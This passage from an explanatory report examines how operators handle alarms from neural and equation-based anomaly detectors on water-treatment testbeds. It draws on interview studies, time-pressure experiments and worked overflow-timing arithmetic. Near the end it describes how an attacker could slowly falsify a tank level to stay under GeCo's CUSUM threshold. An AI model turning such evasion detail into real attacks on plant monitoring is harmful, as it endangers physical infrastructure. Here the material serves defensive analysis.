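The score would still be useful in the case of the falsified tank level, because it would prompt the operator to look when no reading had crossed a limit. It would also give an engineer an approximate time to search in the historian later. But the operator couldn't tell from the score that the problem was in the intake tank rather than in one of SWaT's other five stages, so a field operator wouldn't know where to look. A higher score also doesn't mean a more urgent problem, since a harmless pump start can score higher than a slow overflow.

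The operator also has to decide whether a response is worth the expense and risk. Nunes, Kayan and colleagues interviewed experts with decades of experience in ICS security for *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*. They point out that disconnecting a plant's network to stop an attack costs money and can be dangerous. They also criticise detectors that output only "malicious" or "benign", because these labels tell people outside cybersecurity too little.

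An anomaly score is even less specific, because it does not separate attacks from faults. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) reports interviews with 19 people, including testbed researchers, security experts and engineers at steel and water plants. It concludes that people respond very differently to fault alarms and attack alarms. Staff might replace a faulty sensor and keep the plant running, but an attack might require them to isolate a controller and preserve evidence. The paper warns that a detector could cause staff to shut down a whole unit over a faulty sensor.

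### Diagnosis is harder than detection

In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting these systems, to find out why plants seldom use AI to detect attacks. The practitioners often struggled with tasks other than detection, such as diagnosing an alarm, so the researchers propose building AI tools for those tasks.

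*Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), an earlier poster on the project, divides the work into three phases. Staff set up the detectors before an incident, diagnose and respond to alarms during it, and improve the alarm system afterwards. Most of the detectors discussed so far only raise the alarm, but attribution could help both during an incident and afterwards.

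The interviews also revealed two barriers to adoption, limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. The poster also lists technical capability and regulatory requirements. Limited data is a serious problem for a neural network, which can't learn the behaviour of a channel that the plant doesn't record. To build trust, Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works. A pilot on a plant's own data would also show how many false alarms to expect.

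The interviewees included engineers, vendors and consultants, who may have different difficulties from control-room operators. But the operators at Boxberg also said that narrowing down a cause takes a lot of experience, so the emphasis on diagnosis is probably right.

Respondents to a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, detected 49% of incidents within 24 hours but took more than a month to remediate nearly one in five. This is only indirect evidence of how long diagnosis takes, since remediation includes repairs and restarting the plant.

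False alarms can keep people from investigating an alarm at all. In interviews for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), three participants said they ignored emails about possible anomalies because so many had been false. Every participant used rules that their company had written, and only two companies had developed their own AI detectors. Several of the companies used Dynatrace, a product for monitoring software, so these findings are not specific to plants.

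### Security staff and plant staff

Someone has to judge whether each alarm is true, and in many organisations that person works in security. Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 32 specialists in ICS security, some of them academics, and then another 20 professionals for *Frontline responders*. Of the second group, 18 agreed that they often have to decide whether an automated alert is accurate.

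Nineteen respondents agreed that a human must take part in detecting and first analysing possible security events. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were judging the need for their own profession, and the statement they rated already said that automated systems could not do the work alone. Twelve also agreed that human analysts can detect anomalies that automated systems miss. Asiri and colleagues take this to mean that the respondents consider analysts more effective, but an analyst can catch a few anomalies that a detector misses and still miss many more that it catches.

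In the first survey, 30 of the 32 respondents said that difficulty in telling legitimate from malicious activity was a security gap, and 27 cited a lack of thorough knowledge of how the systems work. Plant staff have much of this knowledge, but they and security analysts often don't talk to each other enough. An analyst may take a changed pump set point for a routine adjustment when a plant engineer would recognise it as manipulation. The engineer may not realise that an unexpected outgoing connection from an operator's screen could be part of an attack.

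With only an unexplained score, the analyst and the engineer could each wait for the other to find a problem, whereas an alarm that identifies the pump would at least give them the same place to start.

The respondents also said that data is limited because their organisations may not be allowed to log on to devices that belong to a supplier, or to install monitoring tools on them without the supplier's approval. Many field devices also keep no records useful for security. An analyst who wants to check an anomaly score against a controller's own log may therefore find that the log is inaccessible or does not exist.

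### How many suspects should an alarm list?

A detector can list the channels most likely to be responsible for an alarm, but a short list may leave out the right one and a long list takes longer to check. Fung and colleagues surveyed seven practitioners about this trade-off alongside their 2024 test of attribution methods. The survey described an attack on SWaT and showed a sample list of ten channels. Respondents then rated lists of different lengths, each at three possible error rates, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The error rate is the chance that the list omits the manipulated channel.

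| Channels shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 channels then in the data always included the right one but scored only 2.43. A list of five that missed the right channel half the time scored 1.57, and a list of 20 that missed it 10% of the time scored 3.14, or moderately useful.

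For ten channels, the high error rate roughly matches the LSTM's plain error ranking on SWaT, and the medium rate matches the combination of three attribution methods. Switching from the error ranking to the combination would therefore raise the rating of a ten-channel list from 1.57 to 2.86, which is a worthwhile gain but still below "moderately useful".

Fung and colleagues conclude that practitioners prefer lists of 10 to 20 channels, but the longer lists in the survey also had lower error rates, so it is hard to tell whether respondents preferred the length or the accuracy. Where the error rates are equal, longer lists have no clear advantage. At a 20% error rate, lists of two and ten channels both scored 2.86. At 10%, the list of five scored 4.14 and the list of 20 scored 3.14. Respondents may have compared the three error rates offered for each length rather than judging each rate by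 itself, since 10% was the lowest rate for five channels but the middle one for 20.

With only seven respondents, the survey can show very little. Changing one person's rating by one point moves the average by 0.14. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for each average would be about plus or minus 0.9. Comparisons between lists may be somewhat more reliable because the same people rated all of them, but the survey is too small to show whether 10 channels are better than 20.

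Fung and colleagues call the respondents operators, but none reported working in a plant's control room. Most worked in security, engineering or consulting. The only one with "operator" in the job title supervised operators in a ground control centre for unmanned vehicles. The respondents rated a description of a detector and had no alarm to investigate.

Their comments are more informative than the averages. Three complained of false alarms that sent people on "wild goose chases", and two said that alerts came with too little data and context to trace a cause. Two would use attributions to choose follow-up tests or find the right runbook, and another two would combine them with other data, such as the control system's logs. Two generally wanted more information, while one wanted less because false leads take effort to check. One suggested at most ten sensors with a minimal error rate, and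 added that the right number depends on how much work it takes to test each one.

The sample list also gave no expected values, which an operator would need. Its top entry was a pressure sensor with a current value of 19.59 and an anomaly score of 10.11, followed by a valve and a pump. All three belong to SWaT's third stage, which is a useful hint about where to look, but a reader could not tell whether 19.59 was too high or too low.

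### A dashboard for power plant operators

Dix and colleagues, from LEAG and the automation company ABB, built a dashboard that does show expected values. It uses an autoencoder with fully connected layers rather than recurrent or convolutional ones, but it calculates the anomaly score from reconstruction errors in the usual way. They had ten years of data from the Boxberg unit.

The operator first selects a part of the plant, such as a coal mill, and the dashboard displays its anomaly scores over time. Selecting an anomaly brings up several kinds of explanation:

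- a ring-shaped chart of how much each signal contributed, based on its error
- a trend of the actual readings next to the network's reconstruction, which stands for normal behaviour
- earlier anomalies with a similar pattern of errors
- the ordinary alarms that occurred at the same time.

In September 2023, the team interviewed five control-room and field operators for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months, for trainees, to 40 years at the plant. On a scale from 0 to 4, all five gave the chart of contributions the highest rating because it would help them decide where to send the field operator. Most also gave the highest rating to the comparison of actual and normal readings because it would save them looking up the limits.

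The operators liked having the relevant ordinary alarms listed together, because it would save them a search when they needed to act quickly. The developers had doubted that the list would add anything, since the control system already displays those alarms. The operators also asked for a short written summary and for plain names instead of equipment codes, which a young field operator may not be able to read at first glance. The developers added both.

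These ratings are good evidence of what operators find appealing, but much weaker evidence that the dashboard works. The operators had just watched its developers present it, and it ran only on old data. Nobody measured whether it helped them find a cause faster or more often.

An operator could also fully understand the display and still draw the wrong conclusion. With the frozen tank level, for example, the ring chart would rank the healthy inflow meter first, and the trend would show its accurate reading of 40 litres a minute next to a "normal" value of 25. This would convince a field operator to go to the wrong instrument.

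### When operators try to use an explanation

A second study from the same European research project had less encouraging results. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a dashboard with 14 control-room operators, eight from copper processing and six from a pulp mill. The dashboard's network forecasts copper concentration or pulp quality and raises no alarms, so the results apply only partly to anomaly detection.

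The main explanation was a table showing how important each sensor was to the forecast. Most operators didn't understand it at first glance, although it did lead them to look at the most important sensors first. Those who knew little about AI often assumed that an important sensor was a cause of the predicted change. The pulp operators were confused when the table listed the pulp quality measure as important to its own forecast. A network can easily use a quantity's past values to predict its next ones, but operators explain a change by looking for what caused it.

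The operators misread other parts of the dashboard too. Some mistook the ranges showing the forecast's accuracy for limits within which they should keep the process. Most believed the model would adjust the important variables itself to improve the results, probably because much of their existing equipment does something similar. An operator who believed this might wait for the software to fix a problem that it can only predict.

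The two studies reached different conclusions about similar charts, perhaps because the Boxberg operators only said how helpful a chart seemed, while the others had to work out what a forecast meant. The question in the second study was also harder, because identifying which signals the model relies on is further from an operator's usual work than identifying which signals look abnormal.

The 14 operators wanted something close to their existing way of working. They normally plot several variables on one graph and look for a pattern that explains the change. The test dashboard couldn't show all the sensors at once, so they had to remember a value, scroll and compare it with the next. One said that comparing variables would increase trust in the system. A few said they would trust it less if a forecast turned out to be wrong, which no explanation can prevent.

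### What happens to the operator's verdict

The five operators at Boxberg agreed that AI should only alert them and never intervene by itself. They wanted to judge whether an anomaly was real before anyone acted on it. The dashboard let them confirm an anomaly or object to it, and this feature worried them most.

They feared that "chronic dissenters" would object to everything. If the developers retrained the network on those objections, it would stop showing real anomalies. Abdelaty and colleagues' detector would be especially vulnerable because it retrains after every alarm marked as false. The operators liked being able to add a written note, which reminded them of their shift books, but they expected colleagues to leave contradictory notes about the same anomaly.

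The operators in the other study wanted an easy way to give feedback and wanted to know how it affected the model. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who wrongly believe the model controls the process may be afraid to give feedback in case they disturb production. A repair recorded in the field operators' log book would be a more reliable label than a click on a screen, because someone has inspected the equipment by then. But the entry may come hours or days after the alarm, and a false alarm may leave no entry.

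## What does time pressure do to decisions about an unexplained alarm?

In experiments, people with little time usually rely more on software advice, which improves their decisions when the advice is good and worsens them when it is wrong. An unexplained anomaly alarm gives operators little advice to rely on. Most such alarms are also false where real anomalies are rare, so an operator in a hurry may well ignore one. A list of suspect channels can help, but checking it takes time. In the example below, an operator finishes checking the list between five and six minutes after an attack begins, and the tank overflows after eight.

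### How many alarms can an operator handle?

Alarm rates are usually judged against the ISA-18.2 standard and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to ABB, an automation company, it recommends less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another automation company, says an operator can manage at most 12 new alarms an hour over the long term. Emerson adds that these targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, so they are informed judgements rather than measured limits.

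An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive above a certain rate. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

Many plants have been far above the targets. The Energy Institute (2011) lists these industry figures:

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
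|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Alarms standing at any time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

At 2,000 alarms a day, a power plant operator gets one every 43 seconds on average, and one every 1.7 seconds at the peak rate. These figures are old, and some plants have surely improved since.

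A neural detector adds to this load. Without a grace time, Abdelaty and colleagues' detector raised 6.6 false alarms an hour on SWaT, or 158 a day, more than EEMUA's target for the whole plant. With the longest grace time, it raised about 24 a day, a sixth of the target. A detector that raises three a day would hardly change the total. But each of these alarms takes more work than an ordinary one, because an anomaly score comes without a planned response.

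An overloaded alarm system contributed to the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The screens also gave them no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The other failings HSE lists include poor maintenance and an unassessed change to the plant.

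A detector could find this kind of valve fault, because the valve's indicated position would not have matched the flows and levels around it. But the operators already had more alarms than they could use, and another that gave a score without a reason would probably have been lost among them. An alarm that pointed to the valve might have helped, if someone had noticed it in time.

### Following a false alarm or ignoring a true one

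An operator can make two opposite mistakes with an alarm. One is to act on it when it is wrong. In a study of 28 trained pathology experts, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) describe automation bias as uncritically following automated cues, and suggest that time pressure may make it worse by straining people's mental resources. In a control room, an operator might stop a healthy unit because of a false alarm, or send a technician to replace a working flow meter because it came first in a list of suspected components.

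The opposite mistake, called the cry-wolf effect, is to ignore a true alarm after many false ones. ABB warns that in extreme cases, operators may more or less ignore the whole alarm system.

Operators can learn to ignore a detector without being careless. Suppose it raises three alarms a day and each has a 1% chance of being true. The chance that 69 consecutive alarms are false is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%, so an operator has about an even chance of going 23 days without a true alarm. Ignoring the detector would have been the right decision on every one of those days.

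Whether to act depends on more than the chance that the alarm is true. If *p* is that chance, *L* is the loss that a response would prevent and *C* is the cost of the response, then responding is worthwhile when

*p* · *L* > *C*.

With a *p* of 1%, an action is justified only if the loss it could prevent is more than 100 times its cost. Looking at a trend takes almost no effort, so it nearly always meets this condition, but shutting down a unit often doesn't.

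A good explanation can change *p*. Suppose the alarm lists a level, a valve and a flow whose readings contradict each other, and such contradictions are ten times as common in true alarms as in false ones. The odds that the alarm is true then rise from 1 in 99 to 10 in 99, which makes *p* about 9%. The loss now has to be only about 11 times the cost to justify acting. The alarm is still probably false, but the operator has a much better reason to send someone to look at the tank.

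Telling operators to trust the detector more would lead them to ignore fewer true alarms but act on more false ones. Reducing both mistakes requires more accurate alarms or a quick way for operators to tell which alarms are true.

### Advice under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 316 members of the public, recruited online, solved logic puzzles for 20 minutes. Each puzzle listed a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. Software recommended a medicine and gave a one-line explanation. It recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Half the participants worked with a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, although nothing happened if they took longer.

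Some participants saw the advice along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the software when its advice was wrong or second-best.

| | Timer | Accuracy | Time per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | 66% | 86 s | |
| No advice | Yes | 51% | 44 s | |
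| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 s | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79% | 79 s | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 76% | 55 s | 44% |

The timer lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points for people without advice, but by only about three for people with it. Advice therefore helped accuracy more when time was short. But the timer also made people who saw the advice first follow poor advice much more often. Having to answer before seeing the advice gave people some protection against this, but added 14 seconds per puzzle.

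This effect is less certain than the table suggests. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and the timer did not significantly increase their reliance on poor advice. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept up the faster pace after it disappeared. If operators do the same, one hectic hour could affect how carefully they check alarms for the rest of a shift.

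Time pressure can make people less likely to follow an AI's suggestion. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to give their own answer from the time they then had to reconsider it with the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to reconsider, but shortening the time before their own answer had no consistent effect. So an operator who already has a theory about the plant may stick to it if an alarm that contradicts it arrives with little time left to reconsider.

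In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participants decided whether both photos showed the same person, saw the decision of a simulated recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most when they had only two seconds, but on average they still did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones.

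The experiment included only two wrong decisions at each viewing time, so it is weak evidence on whether time pressure makes people accept more errors. The photos had also disappeared by the time participants answered, whereas an operator can look at the trends again.

The order of advice and inspection seems to matter in visual tasks too. In simulated luggage screening, cutting the time per X-ray from 9 to 4.5 seconds made people less accurate even with an aid, if they saw its advice before inspecting the image. When they saw the advice after inspecting the image, the shorter time reduced accuracy only for people working without an aid.

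People may also inspect less when in a hurry. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants searched medical X-rays less under time pressure when they had an automated aid. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured inspection directly by making people uncover each X-ray with the mouse. A control room could collect similar data by recording which trends an operator opens before acting on an alarm.

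Inspecting alarms less isn't always a mistake. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* found that people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an aid when time was short. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarizes the earlier finding that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, but under time pressure they followed it and did at least as well as the aid alone. However, if only one in a hundred of an anomaly detector's alarms is true, an operator who follows them without checking will nearly always be wrong.

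None of these tasks resembles running a plant. In most of them, people also had a complete answer to accept or reject, such as a medicine or a matching face. An anomaly score alone doesn't include a diagnosis, so the experiments apply better to alarms that identify a likely cause.

### Students in a simulated control room

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used a much more realistic setting, a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Their 48 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, not professional operators. About half had written procedures on a screen, and the rest had the same procedures plus an AI system that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do.

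In one scenario, the automatic control of a tank's pressure fails. The AI system reports a control valve failure and tells the participant to switch to manual and set the nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. In another, the main nitrogen supply fails. The system first diagnoses a control valve failure, then checks again ten seconds later, identifies the supply failure and recommends the backup. A participant who acted on the first diagnosis would have lost a little time.

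Participants with the AI system responded significantly faster in these two scenarios. Response times did not differ significantly in the third and hardest scenario, where a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and only a field operator could repair it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants' behavior varied too much in such a complex task for an effect to show.

However, participants with the AI system scored lower when the researchers interrupted them with questions about the plant's current state and what would happen next. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ from the other group's, so they may not have noticed that they understood less. Mietkiewicz and colleagues attribute the lower scores to over-reliance on the system and recommend using it mainly when there is too little time for ordinary procedures. That is reasonable if the system is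 usually right, but a participant who understands the plant less well is also less able to notice when the system is wrong.

This system combined a probability model built from the physics of the process with networks trained by trial and error to fine-tune the settings. It named the fault for people and recommended an action. The faster responses are therefore evidence that good diagnosis and advice help, but they provide little evidence about the effect of an LSTM that only reports a high score.

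Amazu and colleagues used the same simulator for *Managing the unexpected*, and several of them worked on both studies. They divided 92 people, mostly students with an average age of 25, into four groups with different kinds of support, and analysed data from 87. The two studies probably share some participants, so they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

Their comparison of alarm systems is the most relevant to an overloaded control room. One group had an ordinary alarm list, and another had a list that filtered out non-critical alarms. The groups performed much the same in the two easier scenarios, which had few alarms. In the 18-minute cooling scenario, which had an alarm flood, the group with the filtered list made significantly fewer errors (*p* = 0.034) and kept the temperature under control for longer (*p* = 0.002). An error meant letting the reactor reach its highest temperature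 alarm. By the paper's own definition, a longer "response time" is better in this scenario, although the paper describes it as a drawback.

The researchers ran 31 statistical tests on these two groups, so one or two would probably be significant by chance. Seven were significant, five of them in the flood scenario, so the filtering likely had some effect. The plant triggered about the same number of alarms in both groups, so the benefit probably came from which alarms people saw or the order in which they saw them.

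*Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compared paper and on-screen procedures with 46 participants and found little difference between them during an alarm flood. With the screen, participants responded faster in the easiest scenario, but in the hardest one the only change was that they acknowledged fewer alarms. They had slightly better awareness of the situation with paper, and they preferred it. Putting more help on the screen doesn't guarantee that operators will use it well.

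None of these experiments tested how plant operators respond to alarms from an LSTM or CNN detector under time pressure. The five operators who judged the dashboard at Boxberg had no deadline and no fault to find. Testing professionals is possible. Chemical Processing describes an alarm management study in which the Center for Operator Performance used actual operators and a high-fidelity simulator. Until someone runs such a test with a neural detector, estimates of how operators would respond have to rely on results from other tasks and on arithmetic.

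### When is an explanation worth reading?

An explanation helps most when checking it is much easier than solving the problem. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, the explanation was a single intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, which participants could check against the rules on the same screen. An attribution that lists suspect channels is harder to check, because the readings on the screen may not show whether the first channel listed is at fault.

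Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether more information about an aid's reasoning compensates for having less time to decide. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice more accurately when the aid was more transparent, and less accurately when they had less time. Transparency did not reduce the harm from the shorter time, though an explanation can still help someone who has to decide quickly.

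Professionals may not read the explanation at all. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added an explanation tool to the software of 11 working security analysts, who had to decide whether suspicious files were malicious. The tool used a version of SHAP to list the features of a file that had most influenced the AI model. Analysts promoted 17 of the study's 2,834 alerts for further investigation. They opened an older explanation tool for two of the nine alerts promoted before the new tool was added, and the new one for two of the eight promoted afterwards.

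The analysts had quicker sources of information, including the file itself, and the model was only one of several detectors that often contradicted each other. Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that working out one detector's reasoning isn't necessarily the most efficient way to sort alerts. The new tool was in a separate program, and some analysts missed the training, so its failure doesn't prove that explanations are useless to them. The study is still the best evidence on what busy professionals do with explanations in their normal work, although they were not plant operators.

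Suppose one of SWaT's 51 channels is at fault and each takes 20 seconds to check. An operator who checked them in random order would need 26 checks on average, or about 520 seconds. A list of suspect channels would save time if it helped the operator find the fault sooner than that.

Now suppose the alarm comes with ten suspects, and the culprit, if listed, is equally likely to be in any position. When the list includes it, the search takes 5.5 checks on average, or 110 seconds. When it doesn't, the operator checks all ten in vain and then searches the other 41 channels, which takes 620 seconds on average. With the LSTM on SWaT, the plain error ranking leaves out the right channel about 40% of the time, and the combination of three attribution methods about 20%, but the combination needs another 25 to 50 seconds of data. The average times are then

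error ranking: 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 620 = 314 seconds

combination: 25 + 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 620 = 237 seconds.

Even with a 50-second wait, the combination takes 262 seconds, so waiting for the better list saves time on average. Both lists are far better than a random search.

But experienced operators don't search at random. An operator who could find the fault in five checks without help would need 100 seconds, which is less time than searching with the list takes even when the list is right. Such an operator has good reason to ignore the list, much as the security analysts did. The list would help much more if the operator were new or the plant had never had the fault before.

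False alarms add to the search time because there is no fault to find. Checking ten possible causes takes 200 seconds, so if 99 alarms are false for each true one, the operator spends five and a half hours on fruitless checks per real anomaly. After a few weeks, the operator may decide to check only the first two or three causes on the list, which saves time but raises the chance of missing the cause of a real anomaly.

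### Eight minutes until the tank overflows

The average search time matters less when there is a deadline. In the hypothetical tank from earlier, the water rises by 20 mm a minute. If an attacker freezes the level reading when the water is 160 mm below the rim, the tank will overflow in eight minutes.

Suppose the alarm comes after 100 seconds, roughly the delay in the SWaT conductivity attack. The better attribution takes another 25 to 50 seconds, and the operator then spends an assumed 20 seconds on each of ten suspects. The total is

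100 + (25 to 50) + 10 × 20 = 325 to 350 seconds.

This leaves 130 to 155 seconds to close the valve, which is enough if the operator can do it from the control room. The calculation assumes that the culprit is on the list, that the operator starts at once, and that the readings on the screen are enough to identify it. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Total | Time left before overflow |
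|---|---|---|
| None | 325–350 s | 130–155 s |
| The alarm comes after 10 seconds | 235–260 s | 220–245 s |
| Five suspects instead of ten | 225–250 s | 230–255 s |
| Each check takes 40 seconds | 525–550 s | None |
| The detector requires a 300-second run of high scores | 525–550 s | None |
| A field operator needs three minutes to reach the tank | 505–530 s | None |

Doubling the time per check adds as much delay as the 300-second run. The time per check is also the least certain figure, because nobody has measured it. With a 50-second wait, ten checks of 33 seconds each would use up the whole eight minutes. An operator who has to look up limits in another program, as at Boxberg, might easily need that long for each check. Showing each suspect's actual and expected readings side by side could therefore save more time than a slightly better attribution method.

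Other alarms also take time. A flood begins at about one alarm a minute, and at that rate four more would arrive while the operator waits for the list and works through it. If each takes 15 seconds to read and acknowledge, the total rises to between 385 and 410 seconds. At the peak figure for petrochemical plants, 180 alarms in ten minutes, acknowledging each one in three seconds would take 54 seconds of every minute, leaving the operator almost no time for the list.

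With a shorter deadline, waiting for a better list stops being worthwhile. If the tank overflows in four minutes and the alarm again comes after 100 seconds, the operator has 140 seconds left, enough for seven checks. On the earlier assumptions, the error ranking gives the operator a 42% chance of reaching the culprit in time (seven-tenths of 60%). Waiting 25 seconds for the better list leaves time for only five checks and lowers the chance to 40%, and waiting 50 seconds lowers it to 32%. With eight minutes, the operator has time to check all ten suspects on either list, so waiting raises the chance from 60% to 80%.

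The operator can't do this calculation during the attack, because the frozen level reading doesn't show how close the water is to the rim. The screen shows 700 mm whether the tank will overflow in eight minutes or one. A field operator could find out by looking into the tank, but walking there may take most of the remaining time.

Closing the inlet valve before looking for the cause avoids most of this delay. It would stop the overflow whether the level sensor is faulty or an attacker has falsified its readings, as long as the valve still responds to commands. The operator only needs to know which tank is in danger, and an attribution that identifies just the right stage of the plant might be enough. If a few minutes without inflow do no harm, the operator could close the valve for every alarm on that tank, including false ones. But in a reactor that depends on a steady flow of coolant, closing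 the coolant valve could itself cause an accident.

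## Can a detector that people can read do the job as well?

On the standard water testbeds, GeCo, a detector made of readable equations, has performed about as well as the best neural networks. Wolsing and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It derives its equations automatically from the plant's recorded data. There is much less evidence about how it performs in plants with more complicated physics, or about what operators do with its alarms. Other designs keep an opaque network and add something readable, such as a map of the channels the network relied on or a written diagnosis. Researchers have rarely tested these additions with operators.

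### Where the reason comes from

The table shows what an operator could learn from several kinds of detector about the tank whose level reading an attacker has frozen at 700 mm.

| Detector | Source of its rules | Reason for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equation | Engineers write it, or software fits it to data | The level is rising more slowly than the flows require |
| Invariant | Engineers write it, or software mines it from data | The valve is open and the pump is off, but the level isn't rising |
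| Linear model, such as PCA | Software fits it to data | The level no longer varies with the flow (if the input includes earlier readings) |
| Graph network limited to real connections | Engineers supply the connections, and training sets the weights | Something is wrong among the channels of this tank |

An invariant is a condition that always holds in normal operation. Invariants suit control logic, such as a rule that a valve must close above a certain level. Equations suit quantities that change continuously. Equations, invariants and small linear models all give the operator a relationship to check against the plant. A graph network only shows the operator where to look, because its weights are as hard to read as an LSTM's.

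### How GeCo finds its equations

GeCo fits a separate equation to each channel, which predicts the channel's next value from its current value and up to three other channels. Its two standard templates are

*x̂*(*t*) = *a* · *x*(*t* − 1) + *b*₀ + Σ *b*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*t* − 1)

*x̂*(*t*) = *a* · *x*(*t* − 1) + *b*₀ + Π *b*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*t* − 1),

where *x* is the channel itself, the *u*ᵢ are the other channels, and Π means that the terms are multiplied together. The software tries both templates with every possible combination of channels. It fits the coefficients to the first 80% of the normal data and keeps the equation with the smallest mean squared error. For the intake tank at SWaT, it picked out the inflow and outflow meters from 48 channels without any information about the pipes.

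Engineers can add their own templates. For a tank in HAI that receives warm water, Wolsing and colleagues added a formula for the temperature of two mixed liquids. The software then correctly identified the flow rate, the tank's level and the two temperatures as the formula's inputs.

In service, GeCo adds up each channel's errors with the CUSUM method:

*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + |*x*(*t*) − *x̂*(*t*)| − δ).

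The allowance δ is the mean error in training plus one standard deviation. The detector raises an alarm when *C* exceeds its highest value in training multiplied by a safety factor.

In the invented tank, the level should rise by a third of a millimetre every second. GeCo would start each prediction from the reported 700 mm, so the error would stay at a third of a millimetre instead of shrinking as the LSTM's did. If δ is 0.1 mm and the threshold is 7 mm, *C* grows by 0.233 mm a second and the alarm comes after 30 seconds. The equation for the inflow meter would probably still hold, since the valve is open and water is flowing, so an operator would mainly suspect the level sensor.

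An attacker could avoid this alarm by letting the reported level rise at three-quarters of the true rate. The error would then be 0.083 mm a second, below δ, so *C* would stay near zero while the gap between the real and reported levels grew by 5 mm a minute. If ripples or sensor noise pushed δ above a third of a millimetre, the alarm would miss even the frozen reading.

The search for equations is slow. With two templates and *n* channels, the number of fits is

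2 · *n* · [1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6].

For SWaT's 48 channels, this means 1.77 million fits, which take 15 hours on a server that runs 128 calculations at once. WADI's 122 channels require 74 million fits, which take 47 days. The number of fits grows roughly with the fourth power of *n*, so at the same speed the search would take about 36 years for a plant with 500 channels. Engineers can shorten the search by limiting it to neighbouring equipment, but they may then miss unexpected links.

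SWaT also has nearly 37,000 candidate equations for each channel, so a few of the selected equations may fit by coincidence. An engineer who knows the plant can find and remove an equation that links two unrelated instruments.

### What the operator sees

GeCo draws the channels as a graph, linking two channels if the equation for one uses the other, and highlights those whose errors have set off an alarm. In one SWaT attack, the intruders raised a pressure reading in the third stage. The graph highlighted that pressure sensor and the level of the next tank. A plot of measured against predicted values then showed the pressure far above its prediction. Across four datasets, the alarms were on average half a step from the attacked channel in the graph, although this average leaves out channels with no connections.

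Wolsing and colleagues showed GeCo's alarms to six people who work with industrial systems in energy, manufacturing and security. Each examined three attacks on SWaT's intake tank and one false alarm. They misread only one of the 18 attack cases. Three recognised the false alarm, and two more said they could find no attack. All six suggested sensible next steps, such as checking the real water level.

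This is encouraging, but the interviews were far from a control-room test. The participants were contacts of the researchers, and none worked as a plant operator. They had no deadline, and the tank is the simplest part of SWaT. They also didn't try the same cases with a neural detector, so we can't tell from the interviews how much the equations helped.

### GeCo against other detectors

Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five other detectors. The table includes three of them: SIMPLE, a set of four basic checks; the invariants that Feng and colleagues' software mines from data; and Kim and colleagues' LSTM. Each cell gives the share of attacks detected and the number of false alarms.

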